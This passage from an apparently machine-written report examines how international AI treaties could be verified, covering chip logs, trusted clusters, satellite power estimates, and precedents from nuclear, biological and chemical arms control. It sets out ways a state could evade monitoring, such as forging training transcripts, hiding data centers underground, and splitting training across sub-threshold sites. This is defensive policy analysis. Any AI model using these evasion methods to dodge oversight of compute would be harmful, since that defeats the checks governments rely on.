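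Shavit's definition requires that the test almost always accept a true transcript, and that a forger who uses less than a set amount of computing time, F, have only a limited chance of getting a substantially different transcript accepted. The test must also be practical to run. Shavit offers no method that meets this standard and leaves the problem for future work.

Inspectors also see only the part of the model that was on one chip. A forger could try to invent a different model around that part, but would then also need a believable training history for the invented weights. Shavit suspects this is no easier than forging the whole transcript, though he gives an intuition for this and not a proof.

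Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud later made some progress in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), using the fact that a model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just been trained on. If a saved model shows no such improvement on the data the transcript lists for that moment, the transcript is suspect. In experiments, their methods caught all the attacks then known from the Proof-of-Learning literature, but attacks that nobody has thought of yet might still succeed.

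Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh addressed the tolerance for differences between the trainer's and checker's results in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). They had the trainer calculate with extra precision and record how it rounded borderline numbers. This let them repeat training exactly on three types of Nvidia processor, so a checker could demand an identical result. The larger of their two models had 117 million weights, and a model with 400 billion has more than 3,000 times as many.

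In July 2025, Baker and colleagues listed tests to detect code and data designed to defeat partial retraining among open research problems. The central technical problem Shavit had described two years earlier was therefore still unsolved.

### Who controls the recorder?

In a paper on its safeguards work, Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, asks who owns the monitored items and who owns the monitoring system. In most IAEA monitoring, the operator owns the plant and the inspectors own the instrument. The instrument measures something the operator cannot easily fake, such as radiation from uranium. If inspectors doubt a reading, they can bring another detector or take a sample.

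In Shavit's proposal, the operator owns the chip that both trains the model and records hashes of its weights. Inspectors have no separate detector that can show which weights were in the chip's memory at an earlier date. Signing the log does not solve this, because a signature shows only that the chip issued the hash, and a chip with altered firmware can sign a false one.

The operator-owned plutonium detectors show that inspectors can use another party's instrument if they can check its results independently. Neutrons from the plutonium provide that check. The only equivalent for Shavit's log is partial retraining, which is the unsolved part of his system.

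Examining sampled chips for tampering is a reasonable defense against an operator who alters a sound chip after buying it, since most attacks on the hardware would leave damage. Such checks would not help if the manufacturer built in a way to switch off the log, because the chip would look like every other chip of its type. Shavit acknowledges that this could be a problem between powerful states. If China inspected American chips, it would have to trust an American designer, and American inspectors in China might have to trust Huawei.

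Publishing the design of the chip's security components would help. Shavit points to Caliptra, an open design that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to use. Inspectors would still need to know that the factory followed the published design. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the entire structure of an advanced chip once it exists. Techniques that might do so would destroy the chip. Inspectors could sacrifice a few chips to look for a weakness common to all of them, but they would be less likely to find a weakness hidden in only some chips.

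The IAEA also relies on manufacturers, but it chooses them, tests their products, and can replace a camera it no longer trusts. An AI inspectorate that stopped trusting the chips could not require every data center to replace them.

### A yes or no without the secrets

The trusted cluster has a closer counterpart in arms control than the log does. Inspectors can confirm that a container holds plutonium from a weapon by measuring its radiation, but a detailed reading could reveal secrets of the weapon's design. Engineers therefore developed the information barrier, a device that takes the reading, compares it with agreed limits, and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002. Laboratories have built prototypes, but no treaty has made them part of regular warhead inspections.

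The host worries that an information barrier will leak the sensor's reading, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged the light that shows the result. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let inspectors choose some to use and others to take apart. They cannot take home the one that measured the warhead, because it might still contain secret data. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that Apple used in its early computers. It is simple enough to examine, and nobody in 1975 would have had a reason to sabotage it for use in warhead inspections.

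The IAEA has used a similarly limited output in civilian plants. According to the agency, one of its older enrichment monitors gives inspectors only a "go" or "no go" on whether a plant is making highly enriched uranium, and also sends reports on its own condition.

The operator's files would stay inside Shavit's trusted cluster, and its computers would have no outside connection or permanent storage. Only a pass or a fail would come out. Shavit compares such clusters to the secure centers where the US Census Bureau lets researchers use confidential data, but the warhead device is a better comparison because neither side trusts the other when using it.

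The solutions for warheads are hard to transfer to AI chips. An information barrier can use a processor from 1975 because it compares only a few measurements. A trusted cluster has to repeat part of the training of a huge model, so it needs modern AI chips, and Shavit suggests building a cluster for each type of chip. The two sides may not trust the manufacturers of those chips.

The device also measures the warhead directly, while the cluster receives files from the operator. The hashes link these files to the chip's log, so an error in the log also affects the cluster's check. Even a cluster working as intended would approve a permitted run whose snapshots matched and miss a forbidden run that the chip had failed to record.

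The secrecy of the inspectors' tests creates another difficulty, because an operator who cannot read a test cannot be sure that it checks for a violation. Its pass or fail result might instead reveal whether the training data include a particular company's customers. Thousands of such results could reveal a lot, even if each reveals little. Harack and colleagues call for techniques to show that a secret test does what its owner claims, and concede that these may never be perfect. The two sides in a warhead inspection can avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on the few quantities the device will measure.

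### Putting the sensor back outside

In 2025, two reports recommended monitoring AI chips with separate devices. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and described six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations by itself.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | A log of the chip's own work | Inspectors may not trust the supplier |
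| Network taps | A record of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analog sensors | An estimate of total computing, for example from power use | Inspectors need trusted clusters to check the declared work |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Too few people may know, or they may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
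| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the operator's help | Other countries may be unable to confirm it |

The sensors come closest to IAEA practice. Inspectors would measure the electricity used by the chips and estimate the total computing done. They would then rerun samples of the declared work to check that it was real and accounted for that total. An operator could try to hide a forbidden run by declaring an inefficient program, running a faster version, and using the time saved for the forbidden run. Baker and colleagues therefore want researchers to develop ways to estimate how efficiently a given job could run on given chips.

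A network tap would hash the results that chips exchange during training, and the operator would later have to produce data and a program that matched the hashes. Chips of the H100 generation can typically send up to 50 gigabytes per second each to other servers, so the taps for 10,000 chips would have to process up to 500 terabytes per second. They could not store it all, so the operator would have to recreate the data exactly from its own records.

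Harack and colleagues propose two routes to the same kind of evidence. One uses confidential computing, which some leading AI chips already support. It keeps data private while the chip issues a signed statement of which program is running. The other puts recording devices in the network and seals the surrounding hardware so that data cannot take another path. In both cases, a neutral data center, built and guarded jointly, would check the results.

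Harack and colleagues think developers might design, build and deploy devices outside the chip after as little as several months of focused work. Such devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so rivals could make them together or test them more easily. But many questions remain, they say, about the difficulty, cost and time of doing this on a large scale. The estimate of several months is therefore best read as a hope for a first device, not for a working inspection system. Overall, they judge that states cannot verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Miles Brundage is an author of both 2025 reports, so their agreement is not fully independent.

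Naci Cankaya's draft design for data centers tries to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust. All data entering or leaving the building would travel through optical fiber, and a splitter with no electronics would send a copy to the Verifier's computer. That computer would receive everything leaving the building but could send out only a counter, a hash and a signature, and the operator would receive these first. The operator could calculate the same hash to check that the one sent out contained no secrets.

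The operator cannot recalculate the signature without the Verifier's secret key. The American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons showed in the 1980s that some kinds of signature can carry a hidden message, so the Verifier's computer could use them to leak a customer's data a few bits at a time. Designers can prevent this by using a type of signature that has only one valid form for each message.

The Verifier would then choose outputs at random to check. In a sealed room, both sides' computers would receive the model weights and the original question, rerun the model, and check that the hash matched. If 300 random checks reveal no violation, the Verifier can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the outputs break the rules. If sixty days at 300 checks a day reveal none, that limit falls below 0.02 percent. Both figures assume that the check detects any violation in the outputs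 sampled.

Cankaya designed the system mainly for running finished models, where each question gets a separate answer. A training run can continue for weeks without sending anything out of the building, so the traffic record alone would not reveal it. Inspectors would also need a record of how the chips were used over time, perhaps from power sensors. To repeat part of a large run, they might have to take over the whole data center. Newer training methods divide the work among groups of chips that exchange results only occasionally, so inspectors might be able to repeat just one group's share. To do that, they would have to repeat the training exactly, on models far larger than the ones Srivastava and her co-authors used.

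### What inspectors could use in late 2026

The parts of these systems are at very different stages.

| Part | Stage |
|---|---|
| IAEA cameras and radiation monitors | In routine use for decades |
| Information barriers for warheads | Prototypes |
| Confidential computing | Available on some leading AI chips, but not proven against a determined state |
| Exact repetition of training | Tested on small models |
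| Tests for forged transcripts | Tested against known attacks, with no proof of security |
| Weight snapshots for treaty inspections | Shavit's design of 2023 |
| Network taps, power sensors and jointly trusted clusters for AI treaties | Designs, with basic engineering still on the 2025 research list |
| Cankaya's optical system | An early draft |

Baker and colleagues consider the layers that rely on people the closest to ready of the six. They expect operators to be able to bypass both the chip features and the separate devices until researchers make substantial progress.

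Ordinary cameras and power meters would already work in a data center, but they could not reveal a forbidden run on chips declared for customer service.

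## What can satellites and other national technical means see of AI training?

Inspectors need the host's permission to install a camera or power meter in a data center, but a government can photograph the building from orbit without asking. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first limits on nuclear missiles, and they relied only on satellites and other remote sensors to verify them. According to Baker, the Soviet government had rejected inspections because it feared espionage.

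### Why satellites were enough in 1972

The negotiators limited things that satellites could count, so their Interim Agreement on offensive weapons restricted missile launchers rather than warheads. On land, a launcher was usually a silo, a concrete shaft that took months to build. At sea, it was a tube in a submarine, which spent even longer in a shipyard. Later treaties also limited long-range bombers, which are easy to count because they are large and usually parked in the open.

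The agreement also forbade each side to interfere with the other's national technical means or to use "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede them (text reproduced in The Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Baker gives jamming a satellite and putting nets over mobile missiles as examples of what such rules ban. Neither side had to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices," so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

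The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of the same year contained the same two bans. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the treaty also set up a joint commission where the two governments could discuss ambiguous situations. Some later treaties required the owner of the missiles to open a roof so that a satellite could see them inside, and START I banned the encryption of data from missile test flights, with a few exceptions each year.

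Even with such help, a government may see an object long before it can identify it. The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty about five years after Russia began developing the missile in question. An American official's statement suggests that nobody could have recognized the missile as a violation until late in its flight tests. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was still adequate, because Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles even five years after the accusation. A five-year delay would be too slow for monitoring a training run that takes sixty days.

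### A sensor network that no single state owns

Baker defines national technical means as technologies that belong to states, yet he includes the test-ban treaty's network of 300 sensor stations, even though an international organization runs it. The stations pick up sound waves and airborne particles from nuclear explosions. Analysts locate an explosion by comparing when the waves reached different stations, or by using a model to trace the winds backwards from the station that caught the particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

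Who runs the sensors affects who can use the evidence, though not what the sensors can detect. The test-ban organization shares its raw data with all member states, so a small country can check an accusation for itself. Other governments see pictures from an American spy satellite only if the United States releases them, and they may suspect a forgery. Countries host the test-ban organization's stations on their own territory, so its network is a precedent for international monitoring of AI only in countries that agree to take part.

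The test-ban network also relies on distant stations that can detect the waves an underground nuclear explosion sends through the ground. AI training produces no comparable signal, so observers would have to find and study data centers one at a time.

### Five methods that need no inspectors

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the cooperation they require. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need the inspected state's permission. Two methods, tracking the location of chips and having chips report forbidden uses, need special hardware. The other five, which the paper calls national technical means, need little or no access.

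| Method | What it could reveal | How a violator could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Construction, cooling equipment and heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a lake |
| Energy monitoring | A site that uses as much power as thousands of chips | Put the data center inside a power plant |
| Customs data | An unexplained rise in chip imports | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
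| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | What staff know, including the purpose of the work | Employ few people and enforce secrecy |

Only a whistleblower is likely to know what the chips are computing. The other four methods can help a government find a data center or estimate its size. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that national technical means have limited ability to identify violations in software.

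The term "national technical means" is broader here than in arms control, where it refers to remote sensors such as satellites and radars. The difference matters because the 1972 agreements protected these sensors from interference, and no state has made a similar promise about informants in its own data centers. That protection applied only when a state used the sensors consistently with international law. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government might obtain data on another country's power grid through espionage, which few governments would agree to protect. As an alternative, they suggest measuring the grid with special devices, but installing these openly would require the other country's permission, which this group of methods is not supposed to need.

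The precedents cited for tracking purchases are American checks on arms exports and bank reports of suspicious payments. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a closer precedent. Baker writes that it required Iran to notify the UN Security Council of a wide range of nuclear-related purchases abroad and get approval for them. A similar rule for AI chips would make customs data more useful, because any unreported shipment would be a breach. The rule would not cover chips a country makes itself.

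### Estimating a data center's power from above

Researchers can already find many large AI data centers with commercial satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes them from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation where power lines arrive. A sequence of images also shows when workers cleared the land and finished the roofs.

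The cooling equipment allows an estimate of the site's power, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI calculates the power of the computing equipment as

IT power = (capacity of one cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

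For OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources that put the total power of each building between 139 and 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147. In theory, the cooling model can be wrong by a factor of two. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. This is a weaker test than it seems, because the analysts had used the same figures to adjust the model. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true power.

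That margin is large enough to hide a serious violation. If an operator declared 100 megawatts and used 140, the extra 40 megawatts could power about 28,600 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. Those chips could complete a training run of 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in sixty days. Analysts can also misidentify equipment. Epoch AI initially estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another, and it rejected the figure as unrealistic for a building of that size.

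A data center's chip type is harder to establish than its power use. In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted that satellite images could reveal the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes their objection and replies that images can still support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's work supports that reply on power, but Heim and Pilz are still right about chips, because Epoch AI usually infers the type from when the site opened and which chips the owner had been buying.

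Finding out how the site is used is even harder. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole Omaha site has 237 megawatts of computing equipment and chips equivalent to 199,000 H100s. At 400 trillion operations per second each, these could complete about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in sixty days, nearly as much as Grok 4's training run used. But the entry marks even the user, listed as Google DeepMind, as speculative.

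### What happens when the owner does not help

Epoch AI learns of many sites from news reports and company announcements, and it uses permits that American local governments publish online. A government hiding a data center would provide none of these. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent, even though few data centers were being deliberately hidden. Intelligence agencies could probably do better, since they have sharper images and more staff, but they would also have to search countries that publish much less than the United States.

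The main gap in satellite monitoring is small data centers. Epoch AI says it may miss those below 100 megawatts, and the Federation of American Scientists concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities. Yet a 50-megawatt site is large enough to matter to a treaty. It could power about 35,700 chips, which could perform 7.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in sixty days, more than seven times the European Union's reporting threshold.

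Heat should help to find concealed data centers. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for this, and Baker notes that snow doesn't settle on the roof of a heated building. But many factories also give off heat, so a warm roof is only a reason to look more closely.

### Training on many small sites

A violator could also avoid building anything large. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer that spreads a training run over sites with no more computing power than 16 H100s each. A 2025 treaty proposal by Aaron Scher and others would require registration above that size. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, compared with 14 megawatts for a hall of 10,000.

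Rahman simulated a method called DiLoCo, which gives each site its own copy of the model so that chips at different sites don't have to exchange results constantly, as they usually would. Each site makes a series of adjustments to its copy, typically about twenty in his cheaper examples, before sending the other sites a compressed summary of the changes. An internet connection of 100 megabits per second is then enough.

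The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the work. Small sites also have too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. Rahman's simulator accounts for both losses:

quality-adjusted compute = operations performed × η × χ

Here η is the share of the work left after losses from the drift and compression, and χ is the share left after allowing for the badly proportioned model. For a run on 34 sites, η is 0.37 and χ is 0.63. The chips perform about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but a single efficient data center could produce an equally good model with 6.4 × 10²⁴.

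| Threshold the run passes (FLOP, after the losses in η) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Compute an efficient data center would need for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The first row is the most worrying for a strict treaty, since many companies could afford two sites for $1.6 million. It is also the best supported, because the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the threshold in that row. The last row is much less certain, because the simulator's main efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. Even if it is right, $3.8 billion would buy a model that an efficient data center could match with about a fifth of the compute.

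Rahman allows up to two years for each run. A long run normally makes little sense, because a competitor can start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. At the current pace of progress, he puts the longest sensible run at about 4.5 months, but he expects a strict treaty to slow progress, making longer runs worthwhile. To finish a two-year run in 4.5 months, the developer would need at least five times as many chips.

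He concludes that frontier-scale data centers cannot be hidden, but that sites this small would not be detected by their heat or electricity use. The second conclusion is plausible, but the simulator does not test it because it models training, not detection. The 50-megawatt sites that imagery researchers study use more than two thousand times as much power as his 22-kilowatt sites, and data centers become hard to find somewhere between those sizes. If that threshold is 5 megawatts, three hidden sites could hold more than 10,000 chips, and a violator would not need DiLoCo's most wasteful arrangements.

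Monitoring internet traffic would not reveal the training that satellites miss. Rahman calculates that each site could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP with less than 40 megabits per second of encrypted traffic, below the average American household's upload speed.

He instead recommends registering any cluster that has more computing power than 16 H100s or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory that AI chips use. A limit on computing power alone would miss a cluster of 50 older A100 chips, which computes slightly less than 16 H100s but has 4,000 gigabytes of memory and so can hold a much larger model. He estimates that adding the memory limit would force a violator to use about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half.

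Like any duty to declare, registration would make an unregistered cluster a violation in itself, though it would not make a hidden one easier to see. The memory limit would also push violators to use more sites, make more purchases and employ more staff. Rahman therefore combines it with chip tracking, intelligence work, whistleblower programs and challenge inspections. For challenge inspections, he cites the 18 inspections a year under New START, a loose analogy because those were routine visits to declared bases.

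### Spies and whistleblowers

Nuclear inspectors have depended heavily on intelligence agencies. Baker reviewed the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. None of the investigations began mainly through the IAEA's routine procedures. Those in Syria, North Korea and Iran began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq inspectors had special powers after the Gulf War.

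Some tips came late. Western agencies told the IAEA about Syria's reactor only after Israel had bombed it. Iran disclosed one enrichment plant itself, but reportedly only after learning that Western intelligence had found it. No nuclear treaty obliges intelligence agencies to share what they know, and Iraq showed that the designers of the original safeguards were wrong to assume these agencies would reliably discover secret plants. The four cases are a small sample, and they include only facilities that somebody found.

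AI proposals also vary in how much they rely on informants and other intelligence sources. Shavit's system does not rely on informants. Baker's scheme for chip accounts adds tips and broad authority to interview people. Wasil and colleagues include whistleblowers among their five no-access methods, and by 2025 Baker and his co-authors had made whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence three of their six layers of verification.

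The later proposals tend to give more detail about whistleblowers than about spies, although Baker's cases mostly support the use of spies. Wasil and colleagues and Rahman both cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Merrill Lynch, an investment firm, paid $415 million in 2016 to settle a case over its misuse of customers' money, and three whistleblowers later shared $83 million. That program works in a country whose government wants to hear the complaint and can protect the person making it, which is not the situation of an engineer in a secret state data center. Rahman therefore rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programs as high against companies and other private groups but low against states.

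Splitting a training run across sites would at least create more potential informants, because people have to install and repair equipment at each one. But two sites with 16 chips each might need only a handful of trusted employees. Whoever received a tip would also need the right to inspect the reported site, as the IAEA does.

### Would a treaty ban hiding a data center?

One sentence by Wasil and colleagues seems to be the closest that AI proposals have come to the 1972 rules. They suggest that commitments similar to START could prevent interference with remote sensing. They do not propose a ban on concealment, although the evasion techniques they list for remote sensing are underground buildings and hidden cooling. This omission is significant because a state can hide a data center underground without interfering with satellites, so a ban on interference would not cover it.

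A ban on concealment could forbid putting large numbers of AI chips underground or disguising a data center as another kind of plant. Such a site would violate the ban regardless of what was trained there.

The exception for current practices would be the difficult part. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Substations in China are often inside buildings, and in hot countries operators may enclose them to control the temperature. Companies also keep secret which customers rent which sites. If negotiators copied the 1972 exception, all of this could continue. Without it, owners might have to rebuild sites they never meant to hide, and accept the security risks of exposing them.

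One compromise would require visible cooling equipment only at new, large AI data centers. Most modern ones already have it, and Epoch AI expects designs without it to become less practical as chips use more power. The rule would not help detect Rahman's smallest sites, because sixteen chips in an ordinary office need no special concealment.

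## What does the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification warn of?

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers, which each could count by satellite. That year they also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons altogether but provides for no inspections. Satellites could not verify the ban, because a plant that grows bacteria for weapons can look just like one that grows them for vaccines. After signing, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons program in history. An AI rule adopted before anyone has worked out how to check compliance could be broken in the same way.

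### A ban without inspections

Until the late 1960s, diplomats treated chemical and biological weapons as a single problem. Britain proposed separating them in 1968. British officials accepted that nobody could verify a biological ban in the usual sense, but thought it worth having anyway. In November 1969 President Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for a treaty, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that one treaty cover both kinds. The Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

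The Convention bans everything relevant to biological weapons, with no list of forbidden germs, unless the owner has a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit it. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), part of a series of reports on the Convention's meetings, explains that the criterion extends the ban to germs not yet discovered. The Convention has no inspectors, but the criterion means that an inspector would have to judge what a laboratory intended.

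A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or, as CNAS mentions, complain to the UN Security Council. Five countries, including the United States and Russia, can veto an investigation there. Russia made the first such complaint in October 2022, alleging that the United States was doing military biological work in Ukraine. The Council declined to open the investigation Russia wanted.

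### The Soviet program

Around the time the Convention took effect, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organization that made medicines and secretly developed biological weapons. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth and asked for an explanation, but it had no right to visit the site. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site on the same day.

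Firm evidence of the wider program came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. In January 1991, British and American specialists visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had hidden a great deal, but the visitors still saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work. They left convinced that the program was real, but without evidence the Soviet government would accept as proof. A 1992 agreement provided for more visits, but Russia kept its military laboratories closed and the visits ended in the mid-1990s. The US government still accuses Russia of having an offensive program, which Russia denies.

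Pasechnik defected about fifteen years after Biopreparat was founded. That delay was a clear failure by Nitze's standard, which requires detection in time to respond.

The lack of inspections also hurt the United States, which had kept its promise. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States was running a secret program of its own. In December 1991 he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and concluded that there was no such program. Until then, the United States had no good way to show that it was complying, and Soviet scientists could tell themselves that they were only keeping up.

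### Annual reports, an expert study and a rejected protocol

In 1986 the members agreed to exchange annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They extended these "confidence-building measures" in 1991 to include vaccine plants and past weapons programs. The Soviet Union took part while its weapons program continued. No inspector checks the reports, so they cannot establish that a member's account is correct, let alone complete. CBW Events (2025) counted 117 reports for 2025, the sixth record in a row, but more than a third of the members had not sent one.

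The 1991 conference also asked government experts whether verification was technically possible. Between March 1992 and September 1993, they examined 21 measures, including declarations, satellite images, interviews, audits, sampling and instruments left on site. They concluded that no single measure would be enough, but some, especially in combination, could increase confidence that members were complying.

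Formal talks on a protocol to add to the treaty began in 1995. By the spring of 2001, the chair, Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their biodefense programs and certain laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organization would have made a limited number of visits to declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

On July 25, 2001, the United States rejected the draft verification protocol. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that it would not catch a country determined to cheat and would put biodefense work and trade secrets at risk. That December, the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year without reaching agreement.

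### Where the talks stand in 2026

Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when the members set up a working group on strengthening the Convention. The diplomat who presided over that decision said it had ended a "21-year-old deadlock," according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group covers seven subjects and needs consensus on all of them. It failed to finish its report in December 2025, when the session closed with delegates on page 21 of a 29-page draft (CBW Events, 2025).

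By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, some of it only informally. Any of them can still withdraw that agreement if the group does not adopt the whole document. The last session is scheduled for December 7–11.

Even complete success would not bring inspections. The members agree that their 2027 review conference should create another group to discuss compliance and verification, but they have disagreed about what it may consider. In February 2026 the United States wanted the group to focus on the articles that ban biological weapons and require their destruction, while many others wanted it to cover more. In August the American delegation questioned a reference to "legally-binding" arrangements. Delegates then agreed on nearly all the wording that sets out what the group would discuss.

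The report could still fail over an issue other than verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* describes deep disagreement over transfers of biological materials and technology. Some states want to make these transfers easier, while others want to keep the right to refuse them. Under the consensus rule, one member that objects to the section on trade can also block the section on verification.

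The American position has been unclear. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would help enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust." Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this a meaningful opportunity for a treaty that critics have long considered weak. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and said little of substance. He did not explain what data the system would use, and without declarations or visits, the system would have little to analyze beyond public information and intelligence.

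### Why biology got no inspections

One explanation is that nobody can verify a biological ban. A state does not need a stockpile, because it can keep a small culture and grow more when needed. With enough nutrients and tank space, bacteria that double every half hour could in theory turn one gram into a tonne in ten hours, since twenty doublings multiply a quantity about a million times. Tracking quantities, as the IAEA does for uranium, would therefore be of little use. The equipment is also ordinary. To test this, a US defense agency bought commercial equipment around 2000 and built a small plant in Nevada that could have made anthrax, though it produced only a harmless relative.

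Iraq provides the best evidence that inspectors can expose a biological weapons program. UN inspectors visited its Al Hakam plant in 1991 and were told that it made animal feed. They later discovered that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient mixture for bacteria, than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents, and the inspectors supervised the plant's destruction the following year. But these inspectors had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, and they still needed four years to expose the program.

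A different explanation is that governments and companies would not risk exposing their secrets. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a particular strain of microbe, which an inspector could carry away on a swab. The main American drug industry association opposed routine visits throughout the talks. The US government had secrets as well. In September 2001, six weeks after the United States rejected the protocol, the *New York Times* revealed the Nevada plant and other undisclosed biodefense projects, some of which outsiders could have mistaken for weapons work. The risk to secrecy was unacceptable to Washington, but the European Union supported the protocol even though it also had large drug companies to protect.

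Some people instead blame the order of events. Negotiators agreed to the ban first because it was achievable, and when they returned to verification they had nothing left to offer in exchange for it. A state that wants to keep its missiles may accept inspections in return for limits on a rival's. But every member of the Convention had already promised to have no biological weapons, so the United States gave up no offered concession when it refused inspections in 2001. This account is weakened by the fact that negotiators did return to verification and worked on a protocol for more than six years.

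Mahley's objections suggest that the first two explanations work together. Washington might have risked some secrets for inspections that were very likely to catch cheats, or accepted a modest chance of detection if inspections exposed no secrets. It concluded that the protocol offered too little to justify what it would expose. The order of events explains why nobody could put much pressure on it to reconsider. The experts' 1993 findings are compatible with this, because a useful measure can still have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits for a particular government.

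### How the chemical treaty got them

The Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer to negotiate. The 1972 biological treaty committed its members to continue talks on chemical weapons, and they finished in 1992. Meanwhile, the superpowers kept large chemical arsenals, and Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population. Waiting for verification therefore did harm, but the resulting treaty sends inspectors into private factories.

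Negotiators had evidence that this could work. From the late 1980s, governments ran dozens of trial inspections in their own chemical plants. The trials showed which records inspectors needed, how long a visit took and where a company's secrets were at risk. The American trial took place in 1989 at a commercial plant in West Virginia. Britain also practiced challenge inspections at its military sites, and its experience helped shape the rules on managed access. Delegates could cite these trials when others claimed that inspections would ruin an industry or expose a base.

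The chemical industry also had reasons to help. Iraq had made its weapons partly with chemicals and equipment from Western companies, which damaged the industry's reputation and threatened it with tighter export controls. In 1989, industry representatives from around the world met governments in Canberra and declared their support for a treaty. The American manufacturers' association advised on the inspection rules and then lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. By then it also had a commercial reason, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join. The association warned in 1997 that American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out.

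Trial visits alone were not enough to produce a treaty. Britain and several other countries also held them at biological plants in the 1990s, but these did not persuade the American drug industry. The chemical weapons treaty had other advantages. An army needs tonnes of nerve gas to fight with it, so inspectors can ignore small quantities. The United States and Russia had also declared their stocks, and each wanted to see the other destroy them.

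AI negotiators could deliberately copy some of what was done for chemical weapons. The practice inspections that Shavit recommends for data centers would serve the same purpose as the trials at chemical plants. Governments could also encourage countries to accept inspections by letting members that do so buy chips freely and restricting sales to everyone else. This would give chip companies the same commercial interest in a treaty that chemical companies had.

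### A success story in AI writing

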